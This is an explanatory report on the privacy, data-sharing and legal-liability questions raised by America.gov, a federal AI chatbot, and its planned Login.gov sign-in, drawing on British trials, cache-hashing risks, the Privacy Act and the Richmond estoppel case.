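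America.gov is easier to access than GOV.UK Chat. Anyone with a web browser can use it, while GOV.UK Chat requires a smartphone and an account with the government's One Login service. Signing in lets users return to earlier conversations but also links those conversations to a code for each user. According to *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service (GDS) privacy notice for the 2025 trial, records stay on GDS servers for 12 months even if the user clears the history. Anthropic receives none of these records because its model runs inside accounts that GDS controls.

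### Which lessons carry over

The error rates from 2024 are out of date, because The Markup tested a system built on models that are now several generations old. Current models would probably answer correctly that New York restaurants have to take cash. Scores can change a lot in a few months, as they did in Vals AI's tests on food benefits. But LITRG found errors in May 2026 in a chatbot that used a much newer model and had been tested for years, so better models have not removed the problem.

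New York's experience with warnings applies to America.gov because it depends more on how people behave than on which model is used. A disclaimer leaves users to check the answers, and the British research found that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the government's website. America.gov similarly advises visitors to double-check its answers, but there appears to be no published research on how many of them take in that advice.

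GDS also has a rule against fixing answers to individual questions. It argues that with so many pages, every improvement has to work across all of them. Adams, by contrast, said he had given his team the whole press investigation so they could fix the problems it reported. Fixing the examples in a news story makes the chatbot look better when reporters repeat them, but may not help a landlord who words the question differently. Retests of America.gov should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat the original prompts.

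The British accuracy figure is also a poor forecast for America.gov because the two chatbots deal with different rules and sources. National rules cover much of what people ask GOV.UK Chat, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set some of their own, and the guidance sits on one website in a common style. America.gov must handle programmes such as SNAP, whose rules vary by state, and it draws on thousands of separately written federal sites. GDS says its chatbot can only be as good as the pages that departments publish, and it had spent more than a decade tidying those pages before it built the chatbot. A user's recourse after relying on a wrong answer also depends on national law.

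## What happens to a question typed into the site

Asking a question can reduce a user's privacy even if the answer is accurate, because the question has to leave the user's computer. Suppose someone types, "I'm a veteran in Tulsa with HIV and I just lost my job. Can the VA pay for my medicine?" The prompt contains no name, but it includes a diagnosis, a city, military service and a job loss. It also goes to the same government that runs the VA, the Department of Veterans Affairs.

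A short notice above the chat, which FedScoop quoted on launch day, asks users to "share only what's needed". It says that the site may use an approximate location and may cache responses for up to two hours, and that the AI providers keep neither prompts nor responses. The site's privacy page promises no web tracking and no saved conversations, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), which relays a report by Nextgov. Both accounts date from the site's first four days, so the wording may have changed since.

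### In the browser

The site's notice advises users to limit what they type, but elsewhere the site invites specifics, "right down to your dates, state, and circumstances", as Scribner reported. To get a useful answer, the veteran has to mention the medicine, the military service and probably the job loss, but could leave out Tulsa. Like the 20-year-old with a childhood passport, most people can't tell in advance which details matter.

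Software can remove some personal details from a question before it leaves the user's computer. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a filter that the National Design Studio built to run inside the browser. Fixed patterns catch Social Security and other ID numbers, and a small language model catches names and street addresses. The filter has to be small because people must download it before using it. Groot and Coristine put the size of OpenAI's comparable filter at about 2.8 gigabytes. Coristine was also the lead engineer of America.gov, so the site may well use Rampart, but this is unconfirmed.

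A filter of this kind would remove nothing from the Tulsa prompt, which has no name, number or street address. It also couldn't remove "HIV" without spoiling the answer. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2026 that experts see a potential trade-off, since removing data to protect privacy can make an AI system perform worse.

Outsiders can check the promise of no web tracking. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 popular chatbots by entering a sensitive prompt and searching the recorded network traffic for the prompt, the chat's web address, names, email addresses and cookies. The same test on America.gov would show whether the page sends the veteran's question to an analytics company, but not what the site's own servers do with it. It would cover only the question box, not the sign-in process, where Kimery (2026), in *America.gov launches with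 privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions*, points to a persistent browser identifier.

The site's promises don't cover copies on the user's own device, such as a screenshot or a downloaded letter. A Washington Post review, carried by the Daily Herald, found a dozen court cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, police or an opposing party found the transcripts on users' devices. For a veteran who shares a computer with a relative, these copies may be a bigger risk than anything on a government server.

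### On the government's servers

America.gov's servers need the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to send an answer back. An IP address usually reveals a rough location, often the right city or region, so the site could place the veteran near Tulsa even if the prompt included no location. The notice doesn't specify whether the approximate location comes from the IP address or from the browser. Browser location can be much more precise, but browsers normally ask the user's permission before sharing it.

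Most web servers also log the time and IP address of each request, which helps operators detect attacks and find faults. Joe Gebbia said at the launch that the platform doesn't track users. That could be true in the ordinary sense even if the site keeps such a log. The wording FedScoop quoted doesn't mention logs.

A log with no prompts in it can still identify someone when combined with other records. Suppose the log shows a message sent from a particular IP address at 2:03:10 p.m., and the cache shows an answer about HIV medicine stored eight seconds later. If few other people were using the site then, anyone with both records can make a good guess at who asked. Deleting the log quickly, or cutting off the last part of each IP address, would greatly reduce this risk.

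### At the AI provider

Next the prompt goes to Gemini or Grok. A language model can't work on scrambled text, so the computer running the model handles the words "veteran" and "HIV" in readable form.

The promise that providers don't retain prompts is valuable, but it still allows them brief access to the prompts. The GSA makes a stronger promise for USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. It states on the USAi privacy page that the model vendors "do not have access to prompts, responses, or uploaded documents", because the models run on cloud systems that have passed the government's security review. America.gov may run its models the same way, in which case the notice understates the site's privacy protection.

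Without a special agreement, providers often keep a lot of user data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot developers' privacy policies, warns about indefinite retention and default settings that let companies collect chats. xAI, for example, trained on realfood.gov conversations by default. Companies that sell access to models commonly store prompts for a few weeks to detect abuse. A promise of no retention therefore depends on contract terms that override these defaults, and on whether those terms allow exceptions, such as for prompts that a safety filter flags.

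Outsiders would have trouble confirming that a provider keeps to even a good contract. Groot and Coristine wrote in June that the privacy guarantees of AI vendors are "almost impossible to verify", because a new version of the software may start logging sensitive information by accident, and an insider or an unknown security flaw could expose it. They were making the case for their filter, and their argument is not evidence that Google or xAI keeps anything. Still, America.gov's lead engineer had publicly doubted this kind of promise three months before the site made one.

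### What the cache keeps

The notice describes the cache as "using a hash of the prompt rather than storing the prompt text". A hash function turns text of any length into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, but a small change to the text gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the text from the hash. The notice doesn't name the function that America.gov uses.

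In the usual design, software hashes each new prompt and checks whether it has recently stored a response under that hash. If it has, it returns that response without sending the prompt to Google or xAI, which saves time and money and is better for privacy. Otherwise, the model writes an answer, and the software stores it under the new hash.

Someone who stole the list of hashes couldn't read the veteran's question from it, but could guess likely questions, such as "does the VA cover HIV treatment", hash each one and look for a match. A laptop can hash a million short questions in about a second. There are at most a billion Social Security numbers, so if the thief knew the rest of a prompt containing one, the same laptop could try every possible number in about 17 minutes.

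Longer prompts are much harder to guess. Suppose the Tulsa question involved ten choices of wording, each with 100 plausible options. That makes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible versions. The laptop would need about three million years to try them all, and hardware 10,000 times faster would still need about 300. But builders often strip out capitals and punctuation before hashing so that more prompts match a stored answer, which also makes guessing easier.

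A match shows only that somebody asked the question within the past two hours. That is harmless for "how do I renew my passport" but less so for a question that includes a person's name.

The stored response probably reveals more about the question than the hash does. The site has to send it to the next person who asks the same question, so it is probably readable, and it may well begin, "Veterans with HIV who have lost their income can..." A thief could learn the subject of the question without guessing. The notice is accurate about the prompt, but the answer can repeat much of what the prompt contained. The cache doesn't necessarily contradict the privacy page, since one answer that the site keeps for two hours without a name is hardly a saved conversation.

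A secret key would make the hashes much harder to attack. The software would mix the key into every prompt before hashing it, so a thief who had the cache but not the key couldn't test any guesses. The operators could still test guesses, unless they replaced the key often and destroyed the old one. Password systems add a different random value to each entry, but that wouldn't work here because the software has to find the right entry from the prompt alone. A secret key also wouldn't hide the responses. The operators would have to encrypt those separately, or not cache answers to prompts that mention a health condition.

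Even without a theft, the speed of an answer might reveal what someone else has asked. If a reply that normally takes several seconds appears at once, someone else has probably just typed the same words. A short artificial delay would prevent this, but a secret key wouldn't, because the site does the hashing itself.

If the hash covers only the prompt, a family in Louisiana could receive the answer stored for a family in Arkansas, with the wrong SNAP income limit. Adding each visitor's state to the hash would prevent that error, but a thief who found a match would also learn which state the question came from.

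### Uploads and speech

The notice covers "prompts", and it's unclear from the wording FedScoop quoted whether this includes files and recordings. Files matter more because people upload letters from agencies, and a letter from the IRS has the recipient's name and address and often part of a Social Security number. Kniep (2026) reports in *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do* that the site promises to remove personal details from a document first, though users can also black them out themselves.

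Scrubbing protects people more if it runs in the browser, because the name never leaves the computer. If it runs on a server, the government receives the whole letter before anything is removed. Names in scanned letters are harder to remove because software must first turn the image into text, and the filter may miss a name that the software misreads. Blacking out the name doesn't always work either, since some programs only draw a box over it and leave the text in the file.

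Software must first turn a spoken question into text. Some browsers send the audio to a server run by the browser's maker, so that company receives the veteran's question before America.gov does. The recording also contains the speaker's voice, which a filter for names and numbers would not remove.

### What FedScoop asked the White House

On launch day, Gebbia called the site "private by design". FedScoop asked the White House that day about the site's privacy protections and the contracts but got no immediate answer.

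The contracts would show whether the no-retention promise binds Google and xAI, whether it covers files and audio, and whether the government has the right to inspect their systems. An auditor with that right could test the promise by entering a prompt with a unique invented phrase, waiting more than two hours, and searching the logs, backups and provider systems for it. Finding the phrase would prove that the prompt was retained, but a clean search wouldn't rule out retention in other cases.

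Britain's notice for its chatbot is much more detailed. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice* names the department legally responsible for the data, lists what the service collects and explains how to ask to have usage statistics deleted. It also covers people who never use the chatbot but whose personal data appears on GOV.UK pages. America.gov could answer questions about such people too, and users can type in details about a spouse or a colleague. All this won't fit in a few lines above a chat box, so it belongs on the full privacy page.

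### Privacy impact assessments

A privacy impact assessment describes what personal information a federal agency's system collects, why, who receives it and how the agency protects it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires the agency to write one before it develops or buys technology that collects, maintains or disseminates information in identifiable form. The agency must also write one before it starts collecting such information electronically from ten or more members of the public. It must publish the assessment if practicable, though it can withhold sensitive parts. Agencies often begin with a shorter document, a privacy threshold analysis, to decide whether they need a full assessment.

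The better reading of the law is that the GSA should write an assessment for America.gov's question box, though this is open to some argument. The law's definition includes information from which someone could reasonably infer a person's identity, even indirectly, and a site that invites people to upload their letters will receive plenty of it. However, the site doesn't ask for names, and officials could maintain that it collects nothing if it saves nothing.

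In a 2025 assessment of ChatGPT, HHS recorded that the application collects only usernames and passwords and doesn't actively seek other personal details. HHS separately addressed users who put a name, address or phone number into a query. America.gov needs the same kind of assessment, with more attention to uploads.

It is unconfirmed whether the GSA has published an assessment for America.gov. The agency posts its assessments on its website. An assessment would put the answers on logs, uploads and providers in an official document that reporters and Congress could hold the agency to. It would not guarantee much by itself, though, because GAO found that the Office of Management and Budget's government-wide AI guidance doesn't specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider.

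Any assessment written for the September version will also need revising when America.gov starts letting people sign in through Login.gov. The budget office's 2003 guidance requires an agency to update its assessment when it adds a way of identifying users to a system open to the public.

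## Signing in with Login.gov and sharing data between agencies

Anyone can ask America.gov a question without an account, but Executive Order 14432 describes the site as a point of entry "through which an individual may sign in". Bureaucracy Times noted the contrast with Gebbia's statement at the launch, where he stressed that nobody has to log in. Both descriptions are accurate, because Gebbia was talking about the current question box, while the order is mostly about the services that officials plan to put behind it.

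Signing in affects privacy because it attaches a person's name to their request. An agency needs to know who someone is before it can change their Medicare plan. If a question is anonymous, someone would have to combine it with other records to connect it to a person.

### What the order requires

Section 4(b) of the order directs the GSA to use Login.gov as "the authentication service for America.gov". Section 5(b)(iii) directs every agency to finish connecting to Login.gov on terms that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had set a month earlier. The order covers only heavily used services, and OMB's instructions for connecting them are due by 28 December.

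The main privacy promise is in Section 2(c), which rules out using the single entry point to build "a centralized Federal system of records" about Americans. The Privacy Act of 1974 defines a "system of records" as a group of records under an agency's control from which staff retrieve information by a person's name, Social Security number or other personal identifier. A database that nobody searches this way falls outside the definition, however much personal information it contains. Separate agency systems that exchange data would arguably not be "centralized" either. The promise is therefore narrower than it may first appear. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress, and these orders normally include a clause that stops people from suing to enforce them.

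In a memo of 31 August, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, the budget office's director, Russell Vought (2026), distinguishes between authentication and identity verification. Authentication confirms that the person at the keyboard controls the account, usually with a password and a second proof such as a code sent to a phone. Identity verification confirms that the account holder is who they claim to be. A website that saves someone's job searches needs only authentication, while one that pays benefits usually needs both.

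Agencies must offer Login.gov on public websites where individuals sign in. If a site also verifies identity, the agency must use Login.gov for that too, unless Login.gov doesn't meet the service's needs. Agencies can keep other options for people whom Login.gov serves badly, such as young people with few official records, or when switching would burden many existing users. They must phase out the rest and promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts. The memo doesn't exempt the IRS, so it covers taxpayers' online accounts even though the executive order leaves tax filing out of America.gov.

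The agencies with the most important public services have until 31 August 2027 to add Login.gov, and the others have another year. An agency that can't meet its deadline must send the budget office a notice that the agency head has personally certified. The target for offering forms and renewals on America.gov is early 2027, several months before the first deadline. The two timetables are compatible because many agencies already use Login.gov, but people may well be able to sign in to America.gov before some of the services they want accept Login.gov.

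### A Medicare user signs in

Suppose a 67-year-old with Medicare and a Social Security pension wants a plan that covers insulin. Today this person can ask America.gov about it anonymously and follow a link to Medicare.gov, where they have a separate account. Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026) reports that Medicare.gov lets people sign in with Login.gov or a commercial service, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has also kept older logins working.

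In the planned version, users would start at America.gov. FedScoop reported that Bati, the design studio's chief information officer, said people would "securely log in through Login" and then see the government services available to them. At the launch, CMS Administrator Mehmet Oz presented a plan in which people would verify their identity through Login.gov and pass the result to CMS, the Social Security Administration (SSA) and the VA.

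Officials have not published each exchange of data, but shared sign-in services generally work as follows. America.gov would send the user's browser to Login.gov with a code identifying the site and a list of the details it needs, such as a name and email address. The user would enter a password and a second form of authentication at Login.gov, and America.gov would not receive the password. A first-time user would also need to prove their identity, for instance with a driving licence and a Social Security number. GAO found that Login.gov shares what it collects with several outside vendors, which help check whether the claimed identity is real. Login.gov would then send the browser back with a digitally signed message confirming who the user is, and CMS would use those details to find the Medicare record.

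| Stage | What the user provides | Who receives it | Status on America.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | The question and an IP address | America.gov, and an AI provider for the question | Available now |
| Signing in | Email address, password, second proof | Login.gov | Part of the passport pilot, planned more widely |
| Proving identity | Personal details and identity documents | Login.gov and its vendors | Part of the passport pilot, planned more widely |
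| Opening a Medicare record | Confirmed identity | CMS | Planned |
| Opening a Social Security record | Confirmed identity | SSA | Planned |

It is unclear what will happen to questions that people type after they sign in. America.gov could then have a person's name and their question about insulin in the same session, so the question would no longer be anonymous. The builders could avoid this by running the chatbot on a separate part of the site that never receives the message from Login.gov. They could also link names to questions on purpose, since a chatbot that knows someone's current plan can give a more useful answer. Before typing anything, users would need to know which design the builders had chosen.

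The Dayton user may also rely on a daughter to manage the account. Vought's memo doesn't apply to websites used solely by people acting for someone else. Without a proper way to authorise a helper, many families will share the password, and Login.gov will record the daughter's visits as her parent's. USDS's *Modernizing Critical Healthcare Systems with CMS* lists caregiver access among the planned improvements to Medicare's website, which would help.

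### How separate records become linkable

Under this plan, CMS keeps the Medicare claims, SSA keeps the earnings history and the VA keeps its medical files, so America.gov needs no copies. Bureaucracy Times infers from the order that records may stay where they are but "a single credential would open all of them". It also points out that the order does not mention the logs created when the credential is used.

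Separate records can be linked if they share an identifier. Suppose Login.gov identifies the Dayton user to every agency as 7F3. CMS stores 7F3 beside a list of prescriptions, and SSA stores it beside a list of past employers. Nobody has merged the databases, but anyone who obtained both could match them in seconds. A sign-in service can prevent this by giving CMS the code 7F3 and SSA the code K92, so that only the service, which knows that both codes belong to the same person, can match the records. The protection largely disappears if the service also sends both agencies the person's name, date of birth and Social Security number.

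The fear that a shared Login.gov sign-in would make agencies' files linkable for the first time is overstated. CMS and SSA already hold Social Security numbers, so they have been able to match records without it for decades. The main obstacles have been law and office practice.

A shared sign-in adds a record of which services a person uses and when. Login.gov's records can show that the same account signed in to the VA on Monday and to a federal jobs site on Thursday. Neither agency would normally know about the sign-in to the other. Most of these records are mundane, but a federal employee who hasn't told a manager about a disability claim might still object to a government log of the visits.

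The GSA also lists Login.gov as a system of records under the Privacy Act, so a central system that identifies people existed before the executive order. The most sensible reading of Section 2(c) is that America.gov will not lead to a central store of everyone's tax, health and benefit files. The privacy impact assessment for Login.gov (GSA, 2025) addresses whether its information can be searched by a personal identifier. The assessment dates from January 2025, twenty months before America.gov opened, so it is due for an update if the new role changes what Login.gov collects or who receives it.

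### The persistent browser identifier

Two weeks before the launch, the trade publication Biometric Update reported that Login.gov had begun giving browsers a persistent identifier (Kimery, 2026, *Login.gov adds persistent browser ID as government pushes universal federal sign-on*). Login.gov attaches the identifier to its analytics records of how people use the site. These records also include IP addresses and information about the browser and device.

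The more specific claims come from a much weaker source. ClawBeat's *Privacy is a promise. Mechanism is the reality* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It describes the identifier as a cookie, a short piece of text that a browser stores and sends back to the site on later visits. Login.gov reportedly sets the cookie when someone first opens any of its public pages, before they sign in, and adds the cookie's code to the analytics records. The cookie reportedly expires after 20 years and stays in place even if the user opts out of the new interface.

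These details are plausible but unconfirmed, though programmers can check them because Login.gov publishes its source code. The 20-year figure would also overstate how long the cookie lasts in practice. Chrome, for instance, deletes any cookie after at most 400 days unless the site sets it again, and users can delete it at any time.

The cookie's reported name, "nds_experiment_uuid", suggests an innocent purpose, which is to test designs. NDS is the National Design Studio, which is helping to redesign Login.gov. Konkel (2026), in *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov*, reported that the GSA decides which changes go ahead. In *Login.gov’s Collaboration with the National Design Studio Moves Forward*, Login.gov announced that the next step would be A/B testing, which compares the results of showing two versions of a page to different visitors. The GSA says that people may see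 different designs during the tests, and that this helps it find problems and introduce changes carefully. The site has to remember which version each browser received, or the page could change from one visit to the next.

That probably explains why the identifier exists, but not why it is a UUID, a long random code that is practically unique to one browser. To remember the version, a cookie needs to contain only "A" or "B", which would be the same for about half of all visitors. Designers can reasonably use a UUID to see whether someone who gave up on Monday came back and finished on Thursday. But a test that lasts a few months doesn't need a 20-year cookie for this, and people who have opted out of the new design should be able to leave the experiment altogether.

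The reported design may make it possible to link an anonymous visit to a person's account. For example, Login.gov's analytics might show that browser c41e opened the sign-in page from a VA link on 2 October and left, then returned on 9 November and signed in. The browser's code connects the two visits, and if the log also records the account, the October visit can be linked to it too. This doesn't show that any official has looked up a person's visits this way or used the data for anything other than testing the design. Evidence of that would have to come from something like an internal document, a record of database searches or an official's testimony.

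Kimery later compared the identifier with America.gov's promise of no web tracking. The two don't necessarily conflict, because browsers normally send a cookie only to the site that set it. Someone who asks America.gov a question and never visits Login.gov wouldn't receive this cookie, unless America.gov's pages load something from Login.gov in the background. The network-traffic test described in the previous section would detect that. People who sign in will pass through both sites, so a promise that covers only one will be of limited use to them.

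In future, deleting cookies may not be enough to stop Login.gov recognising a device. *Login-dot-gov explores more device fingerprinting to combat fraud, AI agents and bots* (Will, 2026) reported in August that the GSA was researching ways to recognise devices by characteristics such as browser version, screen size and installed fonts. There is a good security reason for this, since a device used to apply for benefits under 200 names is almost certainly being used for fraud. But fingerprinting also recognises honest users' devices, and those users can't easily delete the fingerprint. Keeping fingerprints for only a short time and banning their use for anything except security would remove much of the risk.

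### What the Privacy Act allows

Congress passed the Privacy Act after the McCarthy and Watergate eras, when officials drew up lists of enemies and spied on activists, according to *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Computers were making such abuses easier. The Act bars an agency from disclosing a record from a system of records to anyone, including another agency, unless the person it concerns consents in writing or one of twelve exceptions applies.

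Some exceptions are narrow, such as disclosure under a court order. The most flexible is for a "routine use", which is one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish its own description of each routine use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allow 30 days for comment. A court normally considers whether the use is compatible only if someone sues.

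A current dispute shows why this exception matters. On 30 October, SSA announced a Client Data System that combines people's earnings, benefits, marriage histories and staff notes about them. Percival (2026), in *What Social Security’s new system Means for your personal information*, reports that it covers people with Social Security numbers, including those who receive no benefits. Percival cautions that SSA already had a shared database in 2007 and that the documents don't show whether it is collecting anything new.

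According to Data Governance Signal's *23 attorneys general object to DHS access*, the states object to a provision that would allow immigration-related disclosures to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and they want SSA to withdraw or narrow it. The routine uses were due to take effect around the end of November. The legal question is whether immigration enforcement is compatible with the reasons people gave SSA their details. The states have the better intuitive case, since few people who register a marriage with SSA expect that use. The system is separate from America.gov, but it shows why the promise in Section 2(c) offers limited reassurance. An agency can build its own large system and share records from it even if America.gov centralises nothing.

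In 1988, Congress added data-matching rules to the Act that apply when agencies compare computerised records to check whether people qualify for federal benefits or to recover overpayments. The agencies need a written agreement stating the purpose and the records involved. Before they cut off someone's benefits because of a match, they generally have to verify the information independently, tell the person and allow time to contest it. These steps slow the process but are worthwhile, because a match covering Medicare's roughly 70 million enrollees that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 would produce about 70,000 mistakes.

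Much of what officials describe for America.gov could avoid the matching rules because it relies on consent. Vought's memo tells agencies to fill in forms with information from Login.gov if the user agrees and the law allows it. It also tells them to consider the privacy risks, especially if the person gave the information for another purpose. How well consent protects people will depend largely on the consent screen. A request to send a new address to Medicare is easy to understand, but consent means much less when a single "agree" button covers every agency, particularly for someone who can't get a benefit without pressing it.

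The Act has serious gaps. It protects US citizens and permanent residents but not most other immigrants. People who sue for damages have to show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that emotional distress alone doesn't count as damage. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight. The Act may not cover Login.gov's browser identifier, for example. If staff study the analytics only in bulk, the records may not count as a system of records, even though someone could later search them for a particular browser.

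### Why critics are wary

The White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), an order Trump signed in March 2025, tells agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, to the extent the law allows, and to remove obstacles to sharing and combining them. It also seeks data from state programmes that receive federal money, including SNAP. Trump has therefore ordered agencies to pool more of their data while promising that America.gov will not centralise it. Officials can comply with both orders because Section 2(c) of the America.gov order is about access through the site and doesn't stop agencies from combining records for other reasons.

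Schwartz and Trujillo describe three waves of data consolidation, which they regard as unlawful. First, DOGE gained access to agencies' databases. Agencies then shared data with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and the government later tried to use federal data to purge state voter rolls. EFF's lawyers represent federal workers in one of the cases against DOGE, so it is not a neutral source, but the courts have taken several of these complaints seriously.

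Courts have ruled both ways. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland barred DOGE staff from most personal records at SSA. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction on 6 June while the case continued. Days later, a judge in New York granted an injunction in the federal workers' case over personnel records. In August, however, an appeals court threw out a separate order that had limited DOGE's access at the Treasury, the Education Department and the federal personnel agency. These were preliminary rulings about access during the litigation, and none settled whether DOGE had broken the Privacy Act. The status of each case in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

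In January 2026, government lawyers in the SSA case corrected the record, telling the court that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that SSA had not approved for the purpose. This is probably the critics' most useful evidence, because the sharing happened despite official assurances. It also suggests that a promise to keep records with one agency depends on the controls on staff who can copy them.

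EPIC, a privacy organisation, has sued over what it describes as a master database of US citizens, a separate project from America.gov. It argues that the database violates the Constitution, the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act.

Coristine, America.gov's lead engineer, and Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, both came from DOGE. Corcos recently became acting head of Login.gov as well, FedScoop reported, and is keeping his Treasury job. Separate agencies protect privacy partly because officials at one can refuse a request from the other, and that check is weaker when the same person has a senior job at both. This doesn't show that anyone is moving data between the Treasury and Login.gov.

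The critics have good reasons to distrust general promises about government data. But they have not shown that America.gov or Login.gov has given records to DOGE or ICE, and the earlier disputes are not proof that either has.

### The case for a shared sign-in

GSA stresses that one account would reduce the need for separate usernames and passwords. People could also avoid having to prove their identity repeatedly. Nextgov's *CMS touts early uses of new biometric verification tools for Medicare.gov* (2026) quotes an official as saying that 90% of people creating new Medicare accounts had already verified their identity somewhere else. If the Dayton user moves, a consent-based system could update both Medicare and Social Security from one form.

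The government would save money too. Vought complains in his memo that agencies often pay commercial vendors to check details when the government may hold the official record itself. A benefit programme that could confirm someone's age with SSA would not need to buy that information from a data broker, and avoiding the broker might well be better for privacy.

Shared sign-in can also reduce fraud if Login.gov is considerably more secure than the logins it replaces. Suppose someone has five government accounts with separate logins, each with a 1% chance of being broken into during a year. On average, criminals will get into 0.05 accounts a year. If one login with the same 1% risk opens all five, the average is still 0.05, but a single break-in exposes every account. If the shared login's risk is 0.2%, the average falls to 0.01. The benefit also depends on how quickly Login.gov can lock an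 account after a theft.

Login.gov's record is mixed. In March 2023, the GSA's inspector general found that officials had misled other agencies by claiming that Login.gov met a federal standard for identity checks when it did not, according to Nextgov. The GSA later promised to add facial recognition to meet the standard. In July 2026, GAO reported that the GSA still needed to address fraud threats and technical problems. USDS expects better Medicare sign-ins, along with less paper and easier fraud reporting, to save billions of dollars. USDS is promoting the project, so the estimate would be more convincing if CMS published its fraud losses from before and after the change.

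Agencies could get many of the benefits without exchanging more records. The memo gives the GSA until late February 2027 to report on verifiable digital credentials, with veteran status as an example. The VA could give a veteran a digitally signed statement of service to keep on a phone. Another agency could check the signature without contacting the VA, so the VA wouldn't have to learn where the veteran used it. The other agency would learn that the person is a veteran but see no medical files. Login.gov might still log the visit if the veteran signed in there first, so the GSA would need to limit how long it keeps those logs.

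## Who is responsible for a wrong answer

People who lose money by following wrong advice from a federal official usually can't make the government pay. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), which involved an out-of-date form. A benefits chatbot can similarly give wrong answers if it relies on old information.

Charles Richmond, a welder for the Navy in San Diego, retired in 1981 because of poor eyesight and received a disability pension. The pension would stop if he earned at least 80% of a welder's current pay in another job two years in a row, but in 1982 Congress cut the period to one year.

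In 1986 Richmond, by then a part-time school bus driver, had the chance to work overtime and asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him a form containing the same rule. The form came from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal pensions, and had been correct in 1981. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, went over the limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

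He argued for estoppel, a doctrine that stops one side from going back on a statement the other reasonably relied on. A divided appeals court agreed and called handing over the old form "affirmative misconduct". The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two.

### Why Richmond lost

The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law. Congress had appropriated pension money only for people who qualified under the statute, and Richmond had earned too much to qualify. No court could therefore order the payment, however unfair the result. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, warned that officials who disliked a limit set by Congress could otherwise defeat it by telling people that it didn't apply.

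Kennedy also made the practical argument that if the government had to pay for its employees' mistakes, it would give "less advice" rather than better advice, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most. This argument has some force for America.gov, because the GSA might well make the chatbot refuse most questions about benefits if every wrong answer cost money.

But part of Kennedy's argument was that nobody can expect hundreds of thousands of employees across the country to perform perfectly. A chatbot is a single system, which its builders can test before release and correct in one place. However, it can also give thousands of people the same wrong answer, so one mistake could cost much more.

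Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in dissent that lower courts had been accepting some estoppel claims for almost 30 years without a noticeable drain on public money. Justice John Paul Stevens voted against Richmond but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring", because Congress appropriates money for whole programmes and not for each payment.

These objections haven't weakened the rule in practice. OPM later cited Richmond when it denied an employee's claim over the interest on a retirement deposit, although the employee alleged that officials had given inaccurate advice. OPM also relied on the ruling in a case about annual leave.

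### Someone misled by America.gov

The Richmond case involved a human adviser and a printed form, so applying it to a chatbot takes some caution, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who or what gave the advice. Richmond lost even though he had asked the right question and had an official document to support his claim. A user who claims money that a statute doesn't allow is unlikely to win with a screenshot of an America.gov answer.

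Congress did authorise payments to people who qualified for a benefit but didn't apply because the chatbot told them they weren't eligible. But the law usually requires an application, and in *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) the Supreme Court refused to excuse a Social Security claimant who hadn't filed one in time.

Congress then softened that result. Under a 1989 law, people who fail to apply for Social Security benefits because of misinformation can count as having applied on the day they received it, or on the day they became eligible if that came later. The law covers misinformation from "any officer or employee of the Social Security Administration". The GSA runs America.gov, so a wrong answer from the chatbot may not count, although the same answer from a Social Security clerk would. This gap matters more as officials encourage people to ask America.gov first, and Congress could close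 it with a short amendment. The law does not help the family in the earlier food-benefit example, because SNAP is a separate programme.

Courts have sometimes excused a missed deadline when an agency failed to send a notice that the law required. Those rulings probably won't help someone who missed a deadline by relying on the chatbot, because no law requires its reply.

Users have their best chance of invoking estoppel when they are contesting a penalty. The majority left open whether estoppel could ever apply in a case that didn't involve paying money from the Treasury. In a separate opinion, Justice Byron White distinguished between asking a court to make officials break a statute and asking it to stop them from using a discretionary power. Someone facing a fine for doing what a government website advised therefore has a better argument than Richmond had, but still a weak one, since the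 Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel it had reviewed.

### Appeals, waivers and lawsuits

An appeal can correct an agency's mistake, but it can't turn a wrong answer from the chatbot into a right to benefits if the agency later applies the law correctly. Richmond found this when he first took his case to an appeals board. People who never apply have no decision to appeal.

The Social Security Administration can waive an overpayment if the person was not at fault and recovery would be unfair. Congress authorised these waivers, so they don't conflict with Richmond. The agency's regulations cover people who relied on wrong information from an official source, including another agency that they reasonably believed was connected with the programme. America.gov is presented as the place to start with any government question, so it might well count as such a source. A saved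 copy of the chatbot's answer would be useful evidence.

A lawsuit for damages would be much harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some wrongs by its employees, but it excludes misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. The Supreme Court regarded Richmond's claim as, in effect, one for misrepresentation. The same exclusion would most likely bar a user's claim that the GSA had carelessly let its chatbot give out false information.

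Private companies don't have this protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misled about bereavement fares.

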